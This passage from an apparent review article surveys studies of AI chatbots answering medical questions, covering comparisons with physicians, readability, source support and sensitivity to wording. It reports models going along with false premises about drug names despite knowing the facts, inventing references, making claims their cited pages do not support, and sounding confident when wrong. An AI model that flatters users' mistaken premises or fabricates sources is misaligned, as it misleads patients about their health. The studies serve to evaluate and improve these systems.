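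This evidence comes from a developer testing its own product, and the design leaves room for doubt. The physicians had unlimited time to write their replies, but some may have stopped after four sentences because they considered the question answered. The announcement gives no answer lengths and no figure for agreement within the panel, and it doesn't describe any steps to hide who had written each reply. OpenAI also uses physicians' feedback to improve its models. If the panel shares the preferences of the physicians who gave that feedback, GPT-5.5 Instant had in effect been trained to write answers the panel would like, an advantage that the physicians who wrote the competing replies lacked.

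OpenAI had made a similar comparison for HealthBench Professional, its set of clinicians' questions. TechTarget, a technology news site, quotes the company's finding that GPT-5.4, running in its product for clinicians, outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and web access. The answers were scored against rubrics, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a panel preferred overall, but OpenAI again made both the test and the winning model.

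OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes agents, models that click, type and move between programs to complete a task. In the November evaluation, the company tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated tasks from the inbox of a patient-record system. In one task, according to Pennic (2026) in *HLTH26*, the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records, drafted ibuprofen and cast-care instructions for the carer, and left the draft unsent for a clinician to approve.

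Reviewers rated 99% of the agent's work safe across 325 tasks, and physicians called it "very helpful" or "extremely helpful" in 93% of 646 assessments. If the 99% counts whole tasks, they rated two to four unsafe. At that rate, many errors could get through at a hospital that handles thousands of messages a day, depending on how many the approving clinician catches. Pennic reports no scores for physicians on the same tasks, so the figures don't show whether the agent did better or worse than the staff who do this work now.

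### General models against clinical tools

The most disputed of these studies also has no physician-written answers. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared three general models with two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. This is the *Nature Medicine* study cited earlier to show how exam and conversation scores differ. Its third stage used 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during their work.

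Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, because clinicians see it routinely. Six systems each answered 100 queries, and three physicians rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 sets of ratings. The exam and HealthBench scores in the table come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

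| System | Exam questions correct | HealthBench score, of 100 | Physicians' rating of real queries, 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On the real queries, every statistically significant difference was between one of the three general models and one of the other three systems. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical tools, but they agreed poorly about individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20). Each system's average comes from 300 ratings, so the raters' individual quirks largely cancel out, which makes the ranking of the systems much more reliable than one physician's rating of one answer.

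Vishwanath and colleagues report that raters' scores were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time. On a four-point scale, two people scoring at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

OpenEvidence's lowest average rating was for clarity, at 2.84. The researchers sorted the comments that raters had left on low-scoring answers and found 13 complaints that OpenEvidence's answers were disorganised, out of 18 for all six systems. They also found 12 complaints that it had omitted something important for safety, compared with two to four for each general model. The ratings don't show that the clinical tools gave more incorrect medical information. There were four complaints of factual error about OpenEvidence and three each about GPT-5.2 and Claude. Comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards, so these counts are only a rough guide.

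UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models refused 1% to 3%. If the raters scored each refusal as 1, the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate gave would average about 3.7, as high as the general models' scores. Refusing may have been sensible for some of those queries, and UpToDate may have refused the harder ones, but the calculation shows how much a rating can depend on the score given to refusals.

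Physicians could also flag an answer as harmful or as containing invented information. The systems did not differ significantly in how often either problem was flagged, but with 100 queries per system, the study could easily have missed the difference between harmful answers 1% of the time and 4% of the time.

### What the referees and the companies objected to

The first version of the paper had no physicians' ratings. It used exam questions and HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the only grader. A referee pointed out that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the leading models, and that no physician had checked the result. Vishwanath and colleagues then added the real queries and replaced the grader with a panel of three models. Because all three were also among the models being evaluated, the referee still wanted readers to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence,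 and the researchers agreed.

The referees also worried that the systems were tested under unequal conditions. The researchers sent questions to the general models through a programming interface, which let them fix the settings, but had to type them into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions may affect the answers. The exam and HealthBench comparisons are also uneven in timing, because some of the clinical tools' answers date from autumn 2025, while the general models answered in February 2026. The researchers put the real queries to all the systems in February.

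One referee suggested matching the answers for length or format. The researchers declined because length and layout are part of what a clinician gets from each product. That is a good reason if the aim is to learn which product physicians prefer, but it means the study can't separate better medical content from better presentation. The researchers also did not assess the quality of citations, although a clinician may use OpenEvidence or UpToDate to find and check a source.

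*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes how the companies reacted. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that outsiders could not reproduce the study, and that it had no rigorous reference standard. Nearly all preference studies lack such a standard.

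Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman, considered the physicians' ratings the most convincing part of the paper. But Ghassemi told Spichak that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out that study's data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

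The source of the questions may matter as much as who pays. Clinicians at NYU Langone had chosen to send these 100 queries to a general chatbot, so the sample probably includes more of the tasks that general chatbots do well and fewer of the quick evidence searches that clinicians would do in UpToDate. The 620 questions in Feng and colleagues' evaluation have the opposite slant, because physicians had sent them to OpenEvidence.

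## Accuracy and readability of information for patients

A physician rating a model's answer can fill in what it leaves out, but a patient reading it at home usually can't. Suppose a parent asks how to bring down a baby's fever, and the model correctly explains how to dress the baby, offer feeds and check the temperature. If the baby is under three months old and has a temperature above 38°C, that answer is incomplete, because the parent should take the baby to hospital immediately. A good answer has to include that warning in words a tired parent can follow, and make clear what nobody can know without examining the baby.

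Researchers can score some aspects of patient information with the tools DISCERN and PEMAT. DISCERN has 16 questions about the quality of written information on treatments, each scored from 1 to 5, and a total of 63 or more out of 80 counts as excellent. PEMAT gives one percentage for how easy a text is to understand and another for how easy it is to act on. *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs*, a study of information sheets about childhood diseases, set the pass mark at 70% for both PEMAT scores.

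### Questions written to provoke errors

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, *BMJ Open*, April 2026) found that about half of chatbots' answers to health questions were problematic and a fifth were highly problematic. In February 2025, the researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022, more than two years before the test.

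In its announcement, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher BMJ Group defines an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The scoring also considered false balance, which means presenting scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. Some were still ordinary, such as "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?" Others contained a doubtful premise. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* cites a question about how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that raw milk has some. A few were not questions a patient needs answered, such as whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon.

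Half the questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open, typically asking for a list. The published counts give this breakdown:

| Rating | Open questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 51 (41%) | 75 (60%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 (27%) | 41 (33%) |
| Highly problematic | 40 (32%) | 9 (7%) |

AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) argues that most real health questions are open, which would make the 32% more relevant than the overall 20%. But most people don't word their questions to trip up a chatbot, and Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. "Half are wrong" is also too strong, since a somewhat problematic answer may be mostly right but incomplete.

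The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They answered confidently throughout, with few caveats, and refused only two of the 250 questions. The lack of caveats is a fault even in some answers that contain no false statements, because a patient deciding whether to pay for a stem cell treatment, for example, needs to know how weak the evidence is.

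According to BMJ Group's announcement, Grok gave 29 highly problematic answers. That would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the five did not differ significantly in quality. The 29 presumably includes Grok's somewhat problematic answers.

### One contest, reported in June and October

KTVU's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* (2026) reported in June that chatbots were about 76% accurate on health questions. In October, *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (Yesil, 2026) reported an error rate of nearly 24%. Both figures describe the same result from one study, which used chatbot answers from autumn 2024.

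*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long contest at Pennsylvania State University. Thirty-four students and staff put real or imagined health questions to a model of their choice and submitted 212 answers. Of these, 140 came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, 40 from ChatGPT-3.5, 26 from GPT-4o and six from a small Llama model. The organisers paid prizes for the entries with the best answers and $1,000 to the participant whose entries got the highest harm ratings. The prizes therefore gave some participants a reason to look for questions that models answer well, and others a reason to look for questions that models answer badly.

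One physician scored each answer from 0 to 5 for validity, and the 76.2% that scored at least 3, labelled "average", counted as accurate. Only 56% scored 4 or 5, so a threshold of 4 would have raised the share counted as inaccurate from about 24% to 44%.

The news reports say little about the harm scores. About a third of the answers (32.7%) scored 3 or more for potential harm. The typical score was 1 when participants asked as patients and 3 when they posed as medical professionals with a clinical case, so the overall figure probably overstates the danger of answers to patients' questions.

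Penn State's announcement, *Calling Doctor GPT*, puts the models' error rate at roughly double that of human physicians, but no physicians answered the contest questions. When researchers do collect experts' answers, the models can score better. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, graders marked 17.3% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots' answers. Answers that left out key information counted as incorrect, so experts may have lost marks for writing briefly.

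### Ordinary questions

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, typed each of 222 common searches, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", into the public websites of four chatbots in late 2024. None of the questions was designed to elicit bad answers. A physician who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer judged whether it was as good as one a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write.

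The share of answers that fell short ranged from 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43.2% for Llama. An answer could fall short by being confusing or by not asking the patient an essential question. A search such as "How do you fix numbness?" includes almost no details, so a chatbot would need to ask for them. Far fewer answers were unsafe, from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, gives examples of these chatbots recommending water for infants, leaving out emergency precautions about miscarriage, and suggesting that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

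| Study | Questions | An answer failed if | Failed | More serious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | Written to provoke errors | It could plausibly lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 49.6% | 19.6% highly problematic |
| Draelos and colleagues | Common searches | A specialist would have written something better | 21.6–43.2% | 5–13% unsafe |
| Mingole and colleagues | Contest entries | Its validity score was below 3 out of 5 | 23.8% | 32.7% with a harm score of 3 or more |

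The studies used different models, questions and standards, so the table can't show which of these caused the differences in results. None of the percentages is a general error rate for chatbots, and developers have since replaced all the models.

Studies published between August and November 2026 mostly cover one condition each. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* found that 16 of 150 answers about mouth ulcers were potentially unsafe. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested advice for people with diabetes who fast. Of 276 answers, 77% fully followed the guideline, while 11% conflicted with it or were unsafe. In both studies, at most about one in ten answers was unsafe, which is similar to the rates for the 2024 chatbots, though the questions aren't comparable.

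*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, the most recent of these studies, had a better result. Reviewers checked 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained inaccurate or misleading information, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none was potentially harmful. ChatGPT 5.5 made no errors, but it gave only 11 answers, so its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 24%.

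Chatbots can also give unsafe answers on topics that seem harmless. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* covered 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, and all five chatbots gave some potentially harmful content. The concern in the study is whether a chatbot detects when an ordinary diet question becomes a medical one, for instance because the person asking is pregnant.

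### Google's AI Overviews

Google often shows an AI Overview, an answer written by its Gemini model, above the search results without the user asking for one. Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 HealthBench questions between 16 and 18 September 2026, and overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. An automated grader scored 3,474 overviews against HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions (89%) rather than errors (11%). The overviews averaged 283 words, which was also somewhat shorter than the chatbot replies for which physicians had written the criteria. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found the same pattern in Copilot and Gemini, whose answers to patients were highly accurate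 but only moderately complete.

The errors that did appear could be serious. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had listed specific wrong or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one. Those overviews were about 13% of all 3,474, though others may contain mistakes that physicians had not listed. In one example, the claim to avoid was a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

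Overviews did much better on a broader check, with 93.4% passing as free of factual errors. But 28% of those that passed contained one of the specific errors physicians had named. As in the test with planted errors, a general check missed mistakes that a specific criterion caught.

On emergencies, the overviews advised care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of 413 questions. That leaves about 21 for which they did not.

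### Whether better sources go with better answers

The overviews cited only 44.4% of Google's top five ordinary results. They cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer academic and government health sites. Agnoli and colleagues scored the pages on two credibility checklists, whose criteria include whether a page names a qualified author, gives a date and discloses its funding. The overviews' sources scored slightly lower on four of six measures.

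The overviews' accuracy and completeness were almost unrelated to the credibility of their sources. The correlation was −0.05 on one checklist and 0.10 on the other, and even the larger of these corresponds to only about 1% of the variation in scores. Overviews that cited no sources scored 40.4%, and those that cited sources scored 39.2%.

One possible reason is that Gemini answers mostly from what it learned in training and finds links to match. Another is that the checklists give credit for disclosing who wrote a page, and a page that does this can still be wrong or out of date. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

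Mingole and colleagues gave each model passages from medical textbooks, guidelines and research papers that seemed relevant to the question. Medical professionals and students preferred the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote without the passages in 136 of 140 cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and the software may have selected poor passages, but the result shows that good sources don't automatically improve an answer.

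### Invented references, and real ones that don't support the claim

A model that predicts likely words can produce a reference with a believable title, authors and journal for a paper that doesn't exist. When Tiller and colleagues asked for ten scientific references at a time, the typical list was 40% complete, and none of the 25 lists was fully accurate. AIhub mentions wrong authors, broken links and invented papers.

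More recent models still give invented references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids misleading patients with invented ones but leaves them no sources to check.

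When a product searches the web before answering, its links usually lead to real pages, but those pages may not contain what the answer attributes to them. Agnoli and colleagues used a separate program to compare 12,175 statements in AI Overviews with the pages cited for them, and found support for 47.1%. The program was stricter than people who checked a sample, and correcting for that raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all the statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

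In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the cited pages. A reader can discover that a paper is invented by searching for its title, but finding an unsupported claim requires reading the whole page. An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false, and overviews whose statements matched their sources more often were no more accurate than the others.

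The overviews were also more likely to cite no sources when a poor answer could do more damage. They cited none for 17.6% of the questions that the researchers classed as high-risk, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

### How hard the answers are to read

The usual target for patient materials is a US sixth-grade level, which suits a reader of 11 or 12. Researchers estimate the level with formulas. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, uses only the length of sentences and words:

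grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "Take this medication twice daily with food to avoid irritating your stomach" has 12 words and 21 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 1.75 − 15.59, or 9.7. "Take this drug twice a day with food so it does not upset your stomach" has 15 words and 17 syllables, so its grade is 3.6. Replacing "food" with "wine" would make the advice wrong but leave the grade at 3.6, because the formula doesn't measure accuracy.

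Recent models mostly write well above the target grade level. In *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, the average grade level of answers about postnatal depression ranged from 12.6 for ChatGPT-5 to 14.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, which covered young melanoma survivors, found no answer below grade 8. The newer models in the wrist study did somewhat better, with ChatGPT 5.5 at grade 8.1, Perplexity at 9.1, and Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash at about 11. The topics differ, so these results aren't firm evidence that models' answers are becoming easier to read.

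Readability formulas can give quite different grades for the same text. ChatGPT-5's answers on postnatal depression averaged 11.3 on one formula and 15.9 on another, so a gap of a grade or two between studies that used different formulas means little. The formulas also don't account for the length of an answer. In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Claude's and ChatGPT 5.2's answers had similar readability scores, but Claude's ran to 1,241 words and ChatGPT's to 657. A patient may never reach a warning at the end of a long answer, and Draelos and colleagues counted putting one there as a fault.

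These grades mostly describe what models write when not asked for simpler language. *How artificial intelligence can provide information about subdural hematoma* lists this as a limitation of its test, which put the questions to the chatbots without specifying a reading level, as earlier studies had. A patient can ask for plainer words, and current models will readily supply them.

Researchers have measured the reading level of answers much more often than what answers lose when they are simplified. The study of information sheets on childhood diseases describes a trade-off between reliability and ease of reading across five AI systems, but comparing systems can't show what one system leaves out when it simplifies its own answer. To test that, researchers would have to score the original and simplified answers against the same medical criteria.

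When a model simplifies medical advice, the details most easily lost are probably the conditions attached to it. In an invented example, a model simplifies "If a baby under three months old has a temperature above 38°C, go to the emergency department now, even if the baby seems well" to "If your baby feels hot, call a doctor." The second version is much easier to read, but it omits the age, the temperature and the urgency. Short sentences could have kept all three: "Is your baby under three months old? Is the temperature above 38°C? Go to the hospital now, even if your baby seems well."

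## Why agreement varies from one question to the next

A model can agree with physicians on one question and give a very different answer from theirs on the next, even when both questions concern the same illness. Some of this variation comes from the answer format, how much risk a model's or physician's answer allows, and disagreement among physicians. The rest comes from the question and how the model turns it into an answer.

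### Facts the patient leaves out

Suppose someone asks, "Is ibuprofen safe for my back pain?" It is for most healthy adults, for a few days at the dose on the packet, but not for someone who takes warfarin, because ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed and warfarin makes bleeding harder to stop. A physician who checks what else the patient takes will say no if the patient takes warfarin. A model that sees only the question must either ask about other medicines or make an assumption. If it assumes the patient is a healthy adult, it will disagree with the physician even though it has learned about the interaction.

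*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why a fact missing from a question is hard to notice. The question looks complete, the user rarely knows which fact is missing, and the model can assume a likely value without mentioning it. In a longer conversation, every later answer builds on that assumption.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Models asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better than small ones. The queries covered many subjects, and models may ask for clarification more often on health questions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the ChatGPT Health vignettes, 37% of free-text answers to patient-style messages included a question.

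*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* reports that physicians' first replies to patients were often a series of questions. Chatbots often asked questions too, but rarely waited for a reply before answering. The person with back pain may therefore read "yes" and stop before reaching the question about blood thinners.

Current models differ widely in when they ask for more information. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 50 synthetic patient cases in four stages, showing them a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the facts. At each stage, a model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 stages. With three-quarters of the facts, Gemini 3.7 Flash diagnosed 92% of cases. Qwen 3.8 asked for another fact in half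 the cases even when it had all of them. The models weren't told how much was hidden, so some of Qwen's requests were reasonable. The instructions also told the models they could ask, which ordinary users don't do.

A good interviewer also has to know when to stop asking questions. Doctors use a score called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A score of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so further questions can't change the high-risk result. But a patient with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no diabetes could score anywhere from 1 to 4 if their age and history of stroke are unknown.

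In *When to Stop Asking* (2026), Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues showed models 120 pairs of cases like these and asked which case in each pair had enough information. Guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 34.2% of pairs when it answered immediately, but in only 1.7% at its highest reasoning setting. For Claude Opus 4.5, the error rate fell from 42.5% to 12.5%. Both models were much better at recognising missing information when they reasoned first, although in this test the researchers had told them to look for it and given them the scoring rules.

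### Wording that carries no clinical information

A model computes its next word from everything in the message, including the spelling, spacing and tone. If "see a doctor" and "rest at home" are almost equally probable, a change with no medical meaning can switch the advice.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 200 patient messages and four models, including GPT-4. The researchers made nine altered versions of each message, for example by adding typing errors or extra spaces, removing capital letters, or inserting hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of". A "colourful" version added exclamations and words such as "really" and "very". A model's advice can change even when the message doesn't, so they subtracted the rate at which it changed when they repeated the original.

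Typing errors changed the advice on whether to manage the problem at home about 7 percentage points more often than that baseline, and colourful language changed it 13 points more often. On average across the nine versions, the share of patients wrongly told to look after themselves when they needed care rose by about 4 percentage points. Overall accuracy did not change, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed this increase. When the researchers added extra spaces, models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

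An older, small model had written the changes in tone and may sometimes have altered the meaning, so *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later checked whether physicians changed their advice as well. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority on 91.7% of decisions about the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the cases in colourful language lowered GPT-4o's figure by 10 percentage points.

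The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after rewriting. Averaged over four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. Physicians gained 0.8 points, but the comparison favors them because the researchers had selected cases on which most physicians didn't change their minds.

People and models respond differently to changes in how a case is presented. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students judged reworded cases. Changes in tone and gender affected the students' decisions less than the models'. But when a model had rewritten the case as a conversation or a summary, the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home, and the models' decisions did not shift in this way.

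Wording still had a large effect on small models in 2026. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 exam cases as a clinician, as a patient worried about money and work, and as a patient who spoke in terms of family and tradition. Twelve models that anyone can download averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinical version and 54.6% and 53.1% on the two patient versions. In the clinical version of one case, a patient with dementia had no hallucinations. When this was reworded as "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", most of the models changed their answer to a form of dementia known for causing visual hallucinations.

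The patients' versions were more than twice as long and usually added details, so tone may not explain the whole drop. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In the triage rerun, six leading models did about as well with patient-style wording as with the original when they answered by choosing a letter, which suggests they are less sensitive to wording. That experiment did not test typing errors or emotional language separately.

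Wording can also determine whether an important fact comes up. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a study of simulated consultations, models gave vague diagnoses of stomach trouble when a patient talked about "eating too much salt". When the patient in the same case instead mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, models asked about breathlessness when lying down, a sign of heart failure.

### Going along with a false premise

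Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug. A physician asked why one is safer than the other will point this out, but a model may invent a reason. Developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people usually prefer a model that does what they ask. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent five models requests of this kind about 50 drugs. All five could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to spot the mistake. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama models complied with 47. The larger Llama model did best, but refused only 21.

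Agreement with physicians can therefore depend on whether a question contains a mistake. All five models would probably answer "Are these the same drug?" correctly, but someone who assumes the drugs differ gets an explanation of a difference that doesn't exist.

The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them reasons at length before answering. The triage vignettes offer the closest evidence on newer models. In those vignettes, a relative's reassuring remark seemed to sway Claude Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.2. However, a relative's opinion is a milder test than a request based on a false statement.

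### Familiar question patterns

Exam questions tend to repeat the same combinations of symptoms and answers. A model that has learned from thousands of these questions may choose an option because it usually accompanies those symptoms, without working through the case.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on exam questions in which the correct option had been replaced with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to reason before answering, got 6 and 11 fewer questions right. The other four got 18 to 26 fewer right, with the largest drop in Llama-3.3-70B, from 55 correct answers to 29.

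Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models rely on patterns, but the altered questions are also harder. A model can answer an original question by finding one option more convincing than the rest, but to answer an altered one it has to reject every specific option. A model that independently rules out each of three wrong options 90% of the time will rule out all three only 73% of the time. Physicians might also have scored lower on the altered questions, but none took the test.

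The smaller losses for the two reasoning models suggest that leading 2026 models, most of which reason before answering, would also lose less. Such models can still rely on superficial cues. In another part of the experiment, Watanabe and colleagues added one relevant fact to the case that lacked enough information. For example, they might add "no diabetes" to the description of a patient whose age and history of stroke were unknown. The added fact made the case look more complete, but there still wasn't enough information to answer the question. At the highest reasoning setting tested, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%. GPT-5.5's rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

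### Language and national guidelines

The language of a question may change a model's answer, because models learn from much more English text than Georgian text, and medical writing in different languages may reflect different prescribing habits. In *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*, Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 dental cases. In September 2026 they put each case, in Georgian and in English, to the free versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked each question three times, which produced 360 answers. The table covers the first round.

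| Part of the answer that followed the guidelines | English | Georgian |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start an antibiotic | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| First-choice antibiotic, where one was needed | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| When to refer the patient urgently | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Every part, including dose and duration | 57 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

In eight of the nine Georgian answers with the wrong drug, the model chose co-amoxiclav, which acts on a wider range of bacteria than was necessary according to the guidelines. This choice may well cure the patient, but it encourages antibiotic resistance. None of the first-round answers in either language contained any of the dangerous errors the researchers had listed beforehand, such as giving penicillin to someone with a severe allergy to it.

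The researchers found no Georgian guideline on dental antibiotics, so they relied mainly on Scottish guidance. The gap between the languages therefore shows how much more closely the answers in one language matched a British standard, which Georgian dentists may not follow either. If the nine broader choices counted as acceptable, along with their doses and durations, the gap would shrink to 57 against 54, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not examine the models' training data, so the cause of the gap is unknown.

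Guidelines can also disagree with each other. For two of the cases, the researchers' sources gave different advice, so the researchers accepted either version. The scoring rule can also matter more than the language. In the ten cases that did not need an antibiotic, 48 of the 60 first-round answers advised against starting one but suggested a back-up prescription in case the patient got worse. The researchers counted these answers as correct. Under a stricter rule that allowed no prescription, only 12 of the 60 would have been correct.

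### Random sampling

A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next because it draws each word at random. If it picks one of two treatments 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, two runs agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and three runs all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³).

The three chatbots in the dental study were much more consistent than that. Each made the same decision on whether to start an antibiotic in all three runs of every case. When a case needed an antibiotic, the choice of drug was judged the same way in all three runs in 29 of 30 sets in English and 26 of 30 in Georgian. If every case were equally stable, the usual verdict would come up in about 99% of English runs and 95% of Georgian ones. These figures may overstate consistency, because a switch between two acceptable drugs didn't count as a change.

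Other questions still produce unstable answers. When GPT-5.2 had to choose a letter for one asthma case in the triage experiments, it recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs (16%). At that rate, two runs would agree about 73% of the time, mostly because both would give the less urgent answer. A model may also refuse to answer. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers asked each question three times, and Gemini occasionally refused once, twice or every time.

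### Whether a model's confidence gives a warning

Users can't easily allow for these problems, because models sound almost as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings, and asked how confident the models were in each option. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

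The weaker models also tended to be more confident. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 63%. Qwen2-7B answered 46% correctly, with an average confidence of 76%, and was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model generates a confidence figure the same way as any other text, so the figure can be plausible without measuring how likely the answer is to be correct.

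These models date from 2024 or earlier, but ChatGPT Health and the psychiatric chatbots showed the same weakness in the 2026 triage tests.

### Remedies with measured effects

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce these errors. Each row of the table comes from a different task, so the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable.

| Remedy | Models | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
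| Permission to refuse, plus a reminder to recall the facts about the drug | GPT-4o | False requests refused, of 50 | 0 | 47 |
| Further training on 300 false requests | GPT-4o-mini | False requests about cancer drugs refused, of 100 | 12 | 100 |
| Rewriting the patient's account in clinical language first | 11 small models | Accuracy on patients' versions | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| Supplying a care handout | Seven models | Errors in answers about wound care | 63% | 55% |
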